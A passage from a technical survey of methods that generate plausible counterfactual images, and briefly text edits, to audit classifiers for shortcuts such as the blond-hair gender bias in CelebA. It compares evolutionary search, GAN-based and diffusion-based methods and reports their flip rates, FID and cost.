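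An auditor who wanted only one answer could add up each row, but A, B and C would tie at 1.2. Doubling the weight on implausibility makes A best, doubling the weight on failure to change the output makes C best, and halving the weight on size makes B best. The weights determine the explanation, and nobody has a good reason to prefer one set of weights before seeing the pictures. Dandl and colleagues therefore recommend a Pareto set, which lets users weigh the objectives afterwards. They also argue that several counterfactuals can be equally good, and that a set is more likely to include one that suits a user's unstated preference.

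Choosing by a weighted sum of scores can also miss a good compromise. For example, if three candidates score (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two objectives where lower is better, none of them dominates another. With weights that add up to 1, the compromise always gets 0.6, while at least one of the other two gets 0.5 or less, so the compromise is never chosen.

An auditor learns more from the whole front than from any single image on it. Moving from B to C strengthens the effect on the output, from 0.4 to 0.1, but makes the image much less believable. If every candidate with a strong effect looked unreal, that would be mild evidence that plausible edits cannot easily change the model's answer for this anchor. If every such candidate had blond hair, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the model might rely on hair color. This is easy to check because each number in δ corresponds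 to a named attribute.

But an image can be on the front without being a counterfactual. The unedited face is always on the front, because no candidate can dominate a perturbation of zero. Candidate A is nearly such a case. Baia and Cavallaro discard every candidate that leaves the prediction unchanged before they compute the front. They then pick the three explanations on it that are least similar to one another, so the reader doesn't have to look through the whole front. *counterfactuals* has an option to penalize candidates whose prediction is too far from the desired one. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) ranks the objectives by priority instead of using dominance, so a less important objective matters only when candidates are about equal on a more important one.

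### How the search runs

The search in both papers is a form of artificial evolution. It goes through these steps:

1. Draw a population of perturbations at random.
2. Produce new perturbations by recombining existing ones and changing some of their numbers at random.
3. Let the editor draw the image for each new perturbation, and compute the three objectives from the discriminator, the audited model and the length of δ.
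4. Rank all perturbations by dominance and keep the best.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a stopping rule applies, then output the images that no other image dominates.

Del Ser and colleagues use NSGA-II, a standard algorithm of this kind. It puts the non-dominated candidates in a first layer, the non-dominated ones among the rest in a second, and so on. It also favours candidates with few close neighbours, which spreads the answers along the front. They keep a population of 100 and produce 100 new perturbations in each of 50 generations, so each anchor requires about 5,000 queries to the audited model. Recombination has probability 0.9, and each number in δ mutates with probability 1/N, where N is the number of attributes or other values that the search can change.

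*Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) points out that evolutionary algorithms approximate the front without guaranteeing that they find it. If the search finds a plausible image that changes the output, we know such an image exists, but one may still exist when the search finds none. For tabular data, *P²CE* (2026) can return optimal solutions because it searches a grid of possible counterfactuals by branch and bound, which discards whole regions once it can rule out a better answer there.

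A grid would be feasible for the face editor as well if each attribute were either on or off. Thirteen attributes give 8,192 combinations, not many more than the 5,000 images that NSGA-II evaluates. The auditor would lose the intermediate settings and get some nonsensical combinations, such as bald people with bangs, but would see how each attribute acts in every combination with the others. With eleven levels per attribute, there are about 35 trillion combinations, and a heuristic search makes more sense.

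To choose an algorithm, Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser ran NSGA-II and two alternatives ten times on each of five random test images and compared the hypervolume of the fronts. The hypervolume is the size of the region that a front dominates, up to a fixed reference point. With the reference point at (1, 1, 1), candidates A, B and C in the example together dominate 0.316 of the unit cube, and D adds nothing because B already dominates everything D does. A larger hypervolume means the front is better, more spread out, or both.

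SMPSO performed best. It treats the candidates as a swarm of particles that move through the space of perturbations and are drawn towards good solutions found so far. The paper gives no scores for the comparison, and its reference point, (0, −3, 0), is puzzling because the size of a change can't be less than zero. If the formulas hold as printed, no candidate could beat that point and every hypervolume would be zero. The code may have used different signs. The choice of algorithm affects how much of the front the search finds, but the images it does find are still valid findings.

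### Blond hair and the gender classifier

For the 2020 experiments, Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser trained a network with five convolutional layers to tell men from women in CelebA photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. They ran the search on test images, sorted the counterfactuals by the probability of "male", and inspected them by eye.

The search repeatedly gave men blond hair to change the classifier's prediction to "female", and darkened women's hair to change it to "male". The changes were generally larger when the anchor was a woman. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser report seeing the hair pattern in many test images, but they show only two series of pictures and give no flip rate, the share of edited images for which the predicted class changes. Readers therefore can't tell whether blond hair changes the prediction for most men or for a few.

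They also propose choosing the best picture in each series by plotting the probability of "male" and the implausibility score on the same chart and taking the picture where the curves cross. In their own visual judgement, the most believable counterfactual tended to be at that point. The rule is unlikely to carry over to another discriminator, because multiplying all its scores by ten would move the crossing without changing the pictures.

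CelebA's training data probably explains the hair finding. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the standard training set contains 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, along with 71,629 women and 66,874 men whose hair is not blond. About 94% of the blond people are women, so a classifier can improve its accuracy by treating blond hair as a sign of a woman. Blond hair would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for the decision.

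But the editor learned from the same collection and might have picked up the same association. He et al. describe an older face editor that turned all three men in a test into women when asked to change their hair to or from blond. They designed AttGAN to avoid such side effects, and their examples suggest that it mostly does. It even adds moustaches to women without making them look like men. In their measurements, however, it still changed unrequested attributes, slightly more often than the rival editor StarGAN did. If making the hair blond also softens the jaw or adds make-up, the classifier may be responding to those changes.

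Some of the effect that appears to come from hair colour could come from hair length. In the 2022 face experiment, the counterfactuals that pushed the classifier hardest towards "female" had *long* blond hair, although the editor has no attribute for length. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, found that hair length affects the errors of gender classifiers.

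Balakrishnan and colleagues' method addresses this problem. They used StyleGAN2 to generate series of synthetic faces in which one or more attributes, such as hair length and skin tone, change step by step. Because they did not trust the generator to change one attribute at a time, they had people label the attributes of the images and used those labels to correct for unintended changes. They also counted an answer as an error only if it disagreed with the human label for gender, so that justified changes of output were not treated as failures. The synthetic faces pointed to gender, hair length, age and facial hair as sources of error, whereas a conventional test on real photographs pointed to gender and skin colour.

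Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser used a different control. They removed all women with blond hair from the classifier's training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the search. Blond hair still eventually appeared in the counterfactuals of a man, but the probability of "male" now fell sharply even in images without it. For a woman, the search relied more on other attributes, such as age and bangs, and hair colour still seemed to have some influence, though less than before.

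This is the best evidence in the paper. The editor was the same in both experiments, so it alone cannot explain why the results differed. The original classifier probably used hair colour, or something the editor changes along with it.

However, removing the blond women is an imperfect control, because all the blond people who remain are men. The standard training set would then contain 1,387 blond men and no blond women, so blond hair would perfectly predict "male". A classifier that learned this rule would respond to blond hair in the opposite direction. Perhaps it did not learn the rule because blond people would be only 1% of the remaining images. Some fair-haired women also probably stayed in, since *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that CelebA's attribute labels are known to be inconsistent and partly wrong. Keeping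 about 1,500 blond women would have been a better test, because blond hair would then have been equally common in both sexes.

### Six more classifiers

Del Ser and colleagues audited six classifiers in 2022, each with a different generator. They trained the classifiers on images they had not used to train the generators, and measured accuracy on a held-out fifth of the data.

| Task | Generator | Images | Accuracy | Main change in the counterfactuals |
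|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe or other footwear | BicycleGAN | 300 | 94% | Colour |
| Man or woman | AttGAN | 900 | 98% | Blond hair, glasses, smile |
| 1,000 kinds of object and animal (ImageNet) | BigGAN | 1,281,167 | 75% | Colour |
| Chair or Xbox, in 3D | ShapeHDGAN | 600 | 96% | Denser middle |
| Cathedral or office | StyleGAN2 | 540 | 98% | Whiter background |
| Handwritten digit | Conditional GAN | 9,000 | 96% | Missing strokes |

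The researchers argue that the accuracies are high enough to rule out poor classifiers as the reason the counterfactuals work. This argument is only partly convincing. The face classifier had two small convolutional layers and was tested on 180 of its 900 images, all from the same collection. It could score 98% on the test photographs while relying on shortcuts, since they contain the same shortcuts as the training photographs.

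For each task, Del Ser and colleagues drew one anchor at random and inspected its counterfactuals themselves. One anchor is enough to show that a classifier has a weakness, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the weakness matters. They also conclude that understanding a model in this way improves non-experts' trust in it, but they report no test with non-experts in the preprint.

#### Faces and footwear

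The face anchor was a photograph of the actor Viggo Mortensen. Some small changes strongly affected the output, but most of these looked implausible. Large changes almost always affected the output. The more plausible counterfactuals tended to add glasses or a smile, and the strongest ones added long blond hair. The editor has no attribute for smiling, so the smile was presumably a side effect of opening the mouth.

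Del Ser and colleagues then counted these features in the training data. Glasses alone were more common among men, but most people with glasses, blond hair and a smile were women. This could explain why adding glasses to a man helped change his classification to "woman", which would make little sense if each attribute worked on its own. A front can suggest such a combined effect, which a list of single attributes would miss, but one actor's face is weak evidence for it.

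In the footwear task, the anchor was a man's shoe, and all the counterfactuals shown kept its outline but changed its colour. The researchers conclude that the classifier is very sensitive to colour, and that shape matters so much for the task that the search has to preserve it to stay plausible. They point to average images of the training data, in which the shoes have a typical shape and orientation, and the middle of the footwear is darker than the background in both classes. But the outline may have stayed the same simply because BicycleGAN, an image-to-image translation model, generates these shoes by filling in outline drawings. The search could probably change the colour and material but not the outline, whatever the classifier responds to.

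#### Chairs and cathedrals

The chair and the Xbox were three-dimensional shapes made of small cubes. The counterfactuals still resembled chairs but had a denser middle. Del Ser and colleagues checked this with a saliency method, which highlighted the chair's upright, rectangular back. An Xbox is also rectangular. They add that the dataset scales every object to the same size. The classifier therefore can't use the most obvious difference between the two, which is that a chair is much bigger than a games console.

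The cathedral's counterfactuals had a bleached background and few other changes. None of the cathedrals in the training images stood under a completely overcast sky, so the classifier may not have learned to recognise one against a white sky. If so, this is the kind of weakness the audit is meant to find, since anybody could photograph a cathedral on a grey day. But the counterfactuals differed little in how strongly they changed the output, and the researchers caution that a whiter background does not guarantee a wrong answer. They could easily have tested whether it causes errors by photographing cathedrals in bad weather.

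#### A crab in pyjamas

For ImageNet, the researchers used the search to try to turn a fiddler crab into pyjamas. No counterfactual on the front was clearly plausible and also had a strong effect on the output. The plausible ones kept parts of the crab, such as its legs, and took on colours from a picture of pyjamas. The implausible ones resembled pyjamas only in colour.

Del Ser and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the large visual difference between the two classes. There may be no plausible picture halfway between a crab and pyjamas, in which case the search should find none. But the result doesn't establish this, because BigGAN may be unable to generate such a picture, or 5,000 candidates may have been too few to find it. An audit of this classifier would probably have been more useful if it had left the new class open, because users are more likely to encounter a crab that the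 model mistakes for another crustacean.

#### Digits with missing strokes

The last anchor was a handwritten 4. Most of its counterfactuals were incomplete digits, which the classifier tended to confuse with an 8. The researchers suspected that the classifier had trouble with broken digits because nearly all the digits in MNIST are complete. They added an eleventh class to the data, made up of digits with a part erased, and repeated the experiment.

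The new counterfactuals counted as plausible with respect to the extended dataset, but the researchers found that they did not resemble digits at all. Once the dataset includes fragments, a fragment is a typical image, so a plausibility score based on the data gives no basis for rejecting it. The paper's plausibility cut-off doesn't help either. It accepts any image whose discriminator score is at most 0.5 below the anchor's, and nobody had checked that number against human judgement.

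These fragments are plausible by the 2020 definition, because anybody with a pen could draw one. But they have no correct label. If a person can't say which digit a drawing shows, no answer from the classifier would be wrong, so the drawing can't count as a failure of the model.

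## Other ways to generate plausible counterfactual images

The search over facial attributes needs only class scores from the audited model, but its generator needs training images with attribute labels. Most other methods don't need these labels, but many need the audited model's gradients, which measure how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Computing gradients normally requires the model's parameters, so an auditor with only black-box access cannot use these methods.

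### Training the generator against the classifier

X-rays of healthy lungs and of lungs with pneumonia usually come from different patients, so there are no before-and-after pairs to train a generator on. A CycleGAN doesn't need pairs. One generator, G, makes healthy lungs look ill, and another, F, makes ill lungs look healthy. A discriminator for each kind of X-ray checks whether the results look real. Training also penalises any difference between an X-ray x and F(G(x)), which makes G less likely to produce an image of a different patient's lungs.

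The audited model plays no part in this. A CycleGAN learns to change whatever distinguishes the two sets of X-rays, and the classifier may use only some of that, or something else. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, therefore added a term that penalises the generators when the classifier keeps its original answer:

L_counter = E‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖² + E‖C(F(y)) − (1, 0)‖²

Here C returns the probabilities of "healthy" and "pneumonia", y is an X-ray with pneumonia, and E is the average over the training images. If the classifier gives G(x) the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The generators minimise this term together with the others:

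L = L_GAN(G) + L_GAN(F) + 10 · L_cycle + L_identity + L_counter

The two GAN terms come from the discriminators, L_cycle is the penalty for the round trip, and L_identity penalises changes to images that already belong to the target class.

The researchers tested this on a classifier that correctly classified 91.7% of 2,972 test X-rays. With the extra term, its prediction changed for 94.68% of the translated images, compared with 37.75% without it. The rate with the term was 99.77% for healthy lungs and 87.19% for lungs with pneumonia.

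The term clearly works as intended, though Mertes and colleagues point out that this test does not measure how well the images explain anything. I think the plain CycleGAN's unchanged predictions could also be interesting. If a radiologist saw pneumonia in a translated image and the classifier still labeled it healthy, the audit would have found a failure, but the extra term trains the generator to avoid such images.

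Mertes and colleagues call the method model-agnostic because it needs only a classifier that returns probabilities. However, training the generators by gradient descent also requires gradients from the classifier. Each new classifier needs new generators, but once they are trained, each counterfactual takes a single pass. The researchers chose targets of 0 and 1, which push the images far past the decision boundary, because they wanted changes that non-experts could see. They mention that targets of 0.49 and 0.51 would keep the images closer to the boundary.

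GANterfactual changes everything at once, so a viewer has to work out which change mattered. StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), looks for separate attributes. It uses StyleGAN2, which draws an image from a long list of style coordinates, many of which control one visible property each. An encoder compresses a photograph into a code, and the generator redraws the photograph from this code and the classifier's output. The training loss has four parts:

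L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

The first part comes from the discriminator, the second keeps the generator's behaviour smooth, and the third penalises differences between the redrawn image and the photograph. L_cls penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images, so it rises if the generator leaves out a detail that the classifier relies on.

The search for attributes then goes as follows:

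1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not assign to class y.
2. Move each style coordinate up and down in every image, and record the change in the score for y.
3. Ignore coordinates that raise the average score in both directions, and keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise.
4. Set aside the images for which this one change raises the score by more than a threshold.
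5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining images until none are left or there are enough coordinates.

For a single photograph, the auditor can show the coordinates that matter most one by one, or keep adding them until the prediction changes. The paper reports how often changing up to ten of them changed the prediction, for 1,000 random images per classifier:

| Classifier | Generator trained with the classifier | Ordinary StyleGAN2 |
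|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Cat or dog | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinas. The ordinary generator generated only healthy retinas, so none of its coordinates could produce the disease. An attribute editor trained separately from the audited model has the same weakness. The figures for cats and dogs were low because the animals differ in so many ways that ten attributes are too few. With forty, the prediction changed for 94% of the images.

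People have to name the style coordinates by looking at them. In a user test, participants saw two animations of one attribute and had to pick the same attribute from two further animations. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. Others described the main attribute for perceived age in a few words, and all of them mentioned glasses. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) applies StylEx to medical images and cautions that the method does not establish causality.

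### Inverting the classifier itself

StylEx reduces the gap between what the generator can produce and what the classifier uses. An invertible neural network has no such gap, because the same network classifies the image and generates the counterfactual. It keeps all the information that ordinary classifiers discard from layer to layer, so it can recover the image exactly from its features z = φ(x) as x = φ⁻¹(z).

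Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, put a linear classifier on top of such features, with the score f(x) = w · z + b. To make a counterfactual, they move the features along the weight vector w by a step of size α. The new score is:

w · (z + αw) + b = f(x) + α‖w‖²

If ‖w‖² is 4 and the anchor scores −2, a step of α = 0.5 reaches the decision boundary and α = 1 gives a score of +2. Applying φ⁻¹ to the new features produces the image. This requires no search, and the auditor can choose the new score in advance, for instance to show a row of images with evenly spaced scores.

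Moving along w is the shortest way to reach a given score in feature space, but the change in pixels may be large, and several visible properties can change together. Realism depends on training, during which the network learns the distribution of the images as well as their classes. The formula includes no separate check for realism, so a large step may produce features unlike those of any real image.

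The main limitation is that the audited model has to be invertible. Sixt and colleagues trained their own network, which reached 96.7% accuracy on synthetic pictures of two animals built from blocks. An auditor with an ordinary deployed classifier would have to train an invertible substitute, and the counterfactuals would explain the substitute rather than the deployed classifier.

### Guiding a diffusion model

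To edit an existing picture with a diffusion model, counterfactual methods add only some of the noise and then remove it again. The noisy version of an anchor x is:

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. With moderate noise, the pose and outline of a face remain, but finer details such as the shape of the mouth can change.

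The classifier's gradient steers each denoising step towards the desired class, but an ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images, so its gradient on a noisy face may be a poor guide to adding a smile. Training another classifier on noisy images would avoid this, but the auditor wants to examine the existing model. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which solves the problem by computing the gradient on a clean image. At every step, DiME removes all the remaining noise without guidance to get a provisional clean image, computes the gradient on that image, and applies it to the noisy one. Tracing the gradient back through all the denoising steps would take too much memory, so DiME approximates the result by dividing the gradient by √α_t.

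In a test on smiles, DiME changed 97.9% of predictions, compared with 19.7% when the gradient came directly from the noisy image. Adding and removing noise without guidance changed 8.6%, so the direct gradient added only about 11 percentage points.

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. DiME starts 60 steps from a clean image, so it needs 60 denoising operations to look ahead the first time, 59 the next time, and so on, for a total of 1,830. This is in line with the roughly 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report for one explanation. If the prediction hasn't changed by the end, DiME starts again with a stronger push towards the target class. DiME also fails to reproduce some details exactly, such as pendants and hands, and a viewer might mistake these changes for part of the explanation.

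#### Latent and text-guided versions

Latent diffusion methods compress the image with an autoencoder, add and remove noise in the compressed code, and decode the result. Each diffusion step processes fewer values, but the autoencoder's reconstruction quality limits the quality of the final image.

Text-guided versions use a model that generates images from written prompts. They adjust the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, so they need no gradients from the classifier. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) includes one such method, TiME, in its comparison. On CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution set of celebrity faces, TiME's flip rate was 97.1% for smiles and 89.9% for age. For age, a face-recognition network matched only 79.3% of the edited faces to their anchors. On street scenes from the BDD100K dataset, where the classifier decides whether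 a car should drive on or slow down, TiME changed 81.8% of predictions with an FID of 51.5, while DiME changed 90.5% with an FID of 7.94. Text guidance requires less access to the classifier, but it kept less of the original image in these tests.

### Keeping the edit in one place

Two methods from 2026 make diffusion counterfactuals faster and more local. MaskDiME replaces DiME's long look ahead with a one-step estimate of the clean image, an idea from the earlier method FastDiME. The denoising network predicts the noise in z_t, and subtracting that noise gives the estimate. The one-step estimate works badly by itself. In Guo and colleagues' test on smiles, the flip rate fell to 55.2% and the FID rose to 95.76, compared with 3.17 for DiME. Making the guidance eight times as strong raised the flip rate to 100% but left visible artefacts and an FID of 15.94.

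Adaptive masks solved most of this problem. At every step, MaskDiME computes the classifier's gradient on the clean estimate and selects the pixels where it is largest (the top 5% for smiles and 10% for age). It slightly enlarges this region, updates the noisy image only there, and resets everything else to a noisy copy of the anchor. A smaller mask, usually covering half of the selected pixels, limits which changes enter the clean estimate given to the classifier next. With both masks, the FID fell to 0.71 and the flip rate stayed at 100%, compared with 4.21 and 99.7% for a fixed mask.

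*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes 60% of the anchor with 40% noise, then improves this mixture up to 15 times at the same noise level instead of removing the noise gradually. After each improvement, a separately trained network predicts the clean image in one step, and the audited model classifies it. One mask records every region edited so far, so that later steps can build on earlier ones. A second mask, with soft edges, limits which changes become visible.

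After the first step, the strength of the guidance grows with the number of steps taken and is proportional to (0.85 − p)/0.85, where p is the probability of the target class. This factor falls from 0.8 at p = 0.17 to 0.2 at p = 0.68. The search stops as soon as p reaches 0.85, and more than 99% of successful searches stop within ten steps.

Zeng and colleagues added the method's components one at a time, testing them on smiles in CelebA-HQ. With the same one-step predictor, the ordinary denoising path gave a flip rate of 90.3% and an FID of 31.49, while the fixed noise level gave 95.2% and 19.13. Adding FiRe's masks lowered the FID to 3.97, and early stopping later lowered it from 3.47 to 1.98. The masks account for more of the improvement in FID than the fixed noise level that gives the method its name.

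The table compares the methods on the CelebA smile task, using figures Zeng and colleagues report for one classifier. It includes two other diffusion methods, ACE, which starts from an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to make the changes meaningful, and RCSB, which restricts edits to a fixed region. Face similarity compares the edited face with the anchor. Higher is better for the flip rate and face similarity, and lower is better for both versions of FID.

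| Method | Flip rate | FID | Split FID | Face similarity | Attributes changed | Correlation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 4.89 | 0.73 | 3.72 | 2.30 |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 4.18 | 6.13 | 0.76 | 3.12 | 1.91 |
| ACE (L1 version) | 97.6% | 1.27 | 3.97 | 0.87 | 2.94 | 1.73 |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 2.98 | 4.79 | 0.91 | 2.24 | 2.78 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 3.29 | 0.91 | 2.78 | 2.41 |
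| FiRe | 100% | 0.69 | 3.14 | 0.93 | 1.71 | 2.59 |

The FID overstates the progress. MaskDiME's FID is less than a quarter of DiME's, but its split FID is only about a third lower. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that unchanged pixels bias the FID.

The last two columns matter more for an audit. Changing few attributes is usually considered good, since it suggests a small, clean edit. Jeanneret and colleagues object that a method that exposed all of a classifier's shortcuts would have to change many attributes and would therefore score badly. They proposed the correlation difference, which compares how attributes change together in the counterfactuals with how they occur together in the dataset. Lower values mean a closer match. FiRe changes the fewest attributes but does worse than DiME on this measure.

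I don't think the correlation difference is conclusive, because a classifier may have learned only some of the correlations in its training data. But the objection is sound. Using a 5% mask also assumes that the reason for a decision is in one part of the image, so it could hide a classifier's dependence on something like the overall lighting.

Results outside faces are more mixed. On BDD100K, MaskDiME reached a 100% flip rate with an FID of 3.19, while ACE reached 99.9% with an FID of 1.02. On an ImageNet classifier, MaskDiME changed 99.7% of predictions from sorrel horse to zebra, and DiME changed none. RCSB changed 94.7% but had a lower FID, 8.0 compared with 32.5 for MaskDiME. Guo and colleagues note that gradients are noisier in classifiers with many classes, which can misplace the mask. On chest X-rays, where the task was to remove a pacemaker that served as a shortcut, FiRe and MaskDiME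 both reached a 100% flip rate, with FIDs of 17.4 and 22.0.

#### What the speed is worth

Guo and colleagues found MaskDiME to be more than 30 times as fast as DiME. FiRe is about three times as fast as MaskDiME, making 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes with about an eighth of the arithmetic operations. But MaskDiME can reuse existing diffusion models, while FiRe's predictor took 20.4 hours to train for CelebA on four GPUs. By my rough estimate, FiRe saves about 13 minutes per 1,000 images, so it would take some 96,000 counterfactuals to make up the training time. An auditor who wants to examine a few hundred anchors and already has a suitable diffusion model would finish sooner with MaskDiME.

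### Choosing the change by concept

A mask only controls where an image may change. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* describes C-VCE, which lets the user choose what changes. Its denoising network predicts named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", in one layer, then generates the image from these predictions and other features. To make a counterfactual, the user overwrites the predictions, for example by setting "smiling" to 1.

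The network then predicts the noise twice, with the user's concepts and with its own, and exaggerates the difference between the two:

ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(chosen concepts) − w · ε(own concepts)

The paper's main results use a guidance strength w of 3. A gradient mask applies the guided prediction only to the relevant region, and another term pulls the rest of the image back to the anchor. The process takes one denoising run, without DiME's repeated look-ahead.

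On CelebA, the paper compares C-VCE with L-DVCE, a latent diffusion method guided by a classifier. C-VCE changed pixels 31% less on average (0.0156 against 0.0227), and a face detector failed on 2.44% of its images, against 3.84% for L-DVCE. C-VCE's flip rate was slightly lower, at 97.9% against 99.8%. The two methods were nearly equal on realism, with split FIDs of 11.42 and 11.65. These scores come from a different setup, so they aren't comparable with those for MaskDiME and FiRe.

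L-DVCE and C-VCE differed much more when adding beards to women's faces. L-DVCE got the external classifier to detect a beard in 74.8% of cases, often by pasting on hair that looked fake. C-VCE did so in 1.3% of cases and otherwise left the face largely unchanged. The paper presents C-VCE's result as a strength because the method stays close to the training data, and bearded women are very rare in CelebA.

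I think avoiding rare combinations is a serious weakness for an audit. A classifier that relies on shortcuts is most likely to fail on them, and anybody could put on a false beard. A generator that does not draw blond men could not have produced the hair-colour finding of 2020. It is also unclear which classifier's decision C-VCE explains, because the concepts belong to the generator's own internal classifier, and the separate classifier used to measure the flip rate might not rely on the same ones.

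### Editing a foundation model's embedding

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and used as the basis for many narrower ones. CLIP, for example, turns an image into an embedding that captures much of its content. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) make counterfactuals by editing such embeddings directly. Their method, DiDAE, leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a diffusion decoder that turns embeddings back into images. A second code, computed from the anchor, preserves the anchor's background and texture.

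DiDAE splits the embedding z into separate directions. If attribute labels exist, it rotates the directions to match them. Otherwise it uses the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and people have to look at the results to find out what each one means. To explain a particular classifier, it first fits a linear approximation, w · z, to the classifier's output. It then moves the embedding along one direction v by this amount:

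δ = −2 · (w · z)/(w · v) · v

The new score is w · z − 2(w · z) = −w · z, which is the old score with its sign reversed. The algebra resembles that of the invertible network, but here the auditor chooses the direction and can make one counterfactual per direction. The method can break when w · v is small, because the embedding then has to move a long way along v. For a score of 3, it has to move 12 units if w · v is 0.5 and 120 units if w · v is 0.05. A move of 120 units would probably take it far outside the decoder's training data. Bender and Morik report that some edits leave the range that the decoder can handle.

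In one evaluation, a counterfactual counted as successful only if a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the audited one, also changed its prediction. This excludes most edits that only exploit one network's quirks. The audited classifiers recognised blond hair in CelebA, and hair colour was deliberately linked to gender in 98% of their training images.

| Method | Success, ordinary network (ResNet-18) | Success, classifier on CLIP embeddings | Counterfactuals per second |
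|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20.0% | 10.5% | 0.01 |
| ACE | 26.5% | 11.5% | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 12.0% | 11.5% | 1.25 |
| SCE | 92.0% | not applicable | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 42.0% | 49.0% | 12.04 |

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues proposed SCE in 2025. Bender and Morik write that it "slightly outperforms" DiDAE, but on the ordinary network SCE's success rate is more than twice DiDAE's. DiDAE makes up for this with speed, producing about five successful counterfactuals per second, while SCE takes nearly a minute to produce one. An auditor could generate many images with DiDAE and discard the failures, provided the failures don't all come from the same kind of anchor.

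The linear approximation is a bigger concern, because DiDAE cannot find a feature that the audited model uses if a linear function of CLIP's embedding cannot capture it. This problem does not arise when the audited model is itself a linear classifier on the embedding, which is the case the method suits best.

### Access, cost and control compared

| Method | Access to the audited model | Main cost | Control over what changes |
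|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute search | Class scores | Labelled training images; about 5,000 queries per anchor | Named attributes |
| GANterfactual | Gradients during training | New generators for each classifier | None |
| StylEx | Gradients during training, then scores | A new StyleGAN2 for each classifier | One style coordinate at a time |
| Invertible network | Full access to an invertible model | Training the model itself | Only the size of the change in score |
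| DiME | Gradients for every image | About 1,800 denoising operations per image | Very little |
| MaskDiME and FiRe | Gradients for every image | A generator for each kind of image; fast afterwards | The size of the edited region |
| Text-guided diffusion | No gradients | A large image model and tuned prompts | Whatever the prompt can express |
| C-VCE | Its own internal classifier | Labelled concepts; a full denoising run per image | Named concepts, except in rare combinations |
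| DiDAE | Scores, to fit the linear approximation | A decoder for each foundation model and kind of image | One direction at a time |

An auditor without access to gradients can use only the attribute search, text guidance or DiDAE. Of these, only the attribute search uses the audited model's scores to steer every candidate. With the other two, the auditor can submit each finished image to the audited model and keep those that change its answer, which takes one query per image.

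## Plausible counterfactual edits to text for auditing language models

An auditor can test how a language model responds to a small change in a letter, medical record or job application by editing the document, submitting both versions and comparing the answers. Anyone can make the edit by hand, whereas altering a photograph convincingly requires a generative model.

The 2020 definition counts an input as plausible if a person could have made it without a computer program. This is less useful for text because a person can type any string of words, including nonsense. Plausible text has to be text that somebody *would* write.

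The number of changed words is a poor measure of an edit's plausibility. Deleting "never" from "the film was never boring" reverses the review's meaning and leaves an ordinary sentence. Replacing "woman" with "man" in the record of a pregnant patient also changes only one word, but the result looks like a clerical error. Words also can't be changed by small amounts, as pixels can, so a search can't approach the decision boundary gradually.

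### Edits written by people

Early work relied on human writers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people revise texts so that the correct label changed. One task was natural language inference, in which a model classifies a hypothesis as following from a premise, contradicting it, or neither. In an invented example, the hypothesis "a woman is asleep" contradicts the premise "a woman is reading on a train", but follows from it if "reading" is changed to "dozing".

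A model trained on 500,000 original pairs was right on 90.4% of the original test pairs, but on only 54.3% of those with a revised premise and 74.3% of those with a revised hypothesis. A network given only the hypotheses reached 69% on the original task, although a hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to determine the answer. Its accuracy fell to 44% after retraining on original and revised pairs together. The original data evidently contained shortcuts, and the revisions removed many of them.

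Contrast sets apply the same idea to testing. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of labelled inputs within a small distance of an original input. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every member right. This standard is strict, since a model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each of four texts would be consistent on only 66% of such sets. For an audit, the main advantage is that each text comes with its correct label, so an auditor won't mistake a justified change in the model's answer for a failure.

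People tend to edit text in predictable ways. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) attributes some disappointing training results to workers who rely on simple patterns and so change only a few of the features that may properly determine the label. An audit based on such edits would miss the features they leave unchanged. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, also found minimal edits simplistic and generated looser rewrites that read more naturally. However, a larger rewrite makes it harder to tell which change affected the model's output.

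### Editors trained to rewrite

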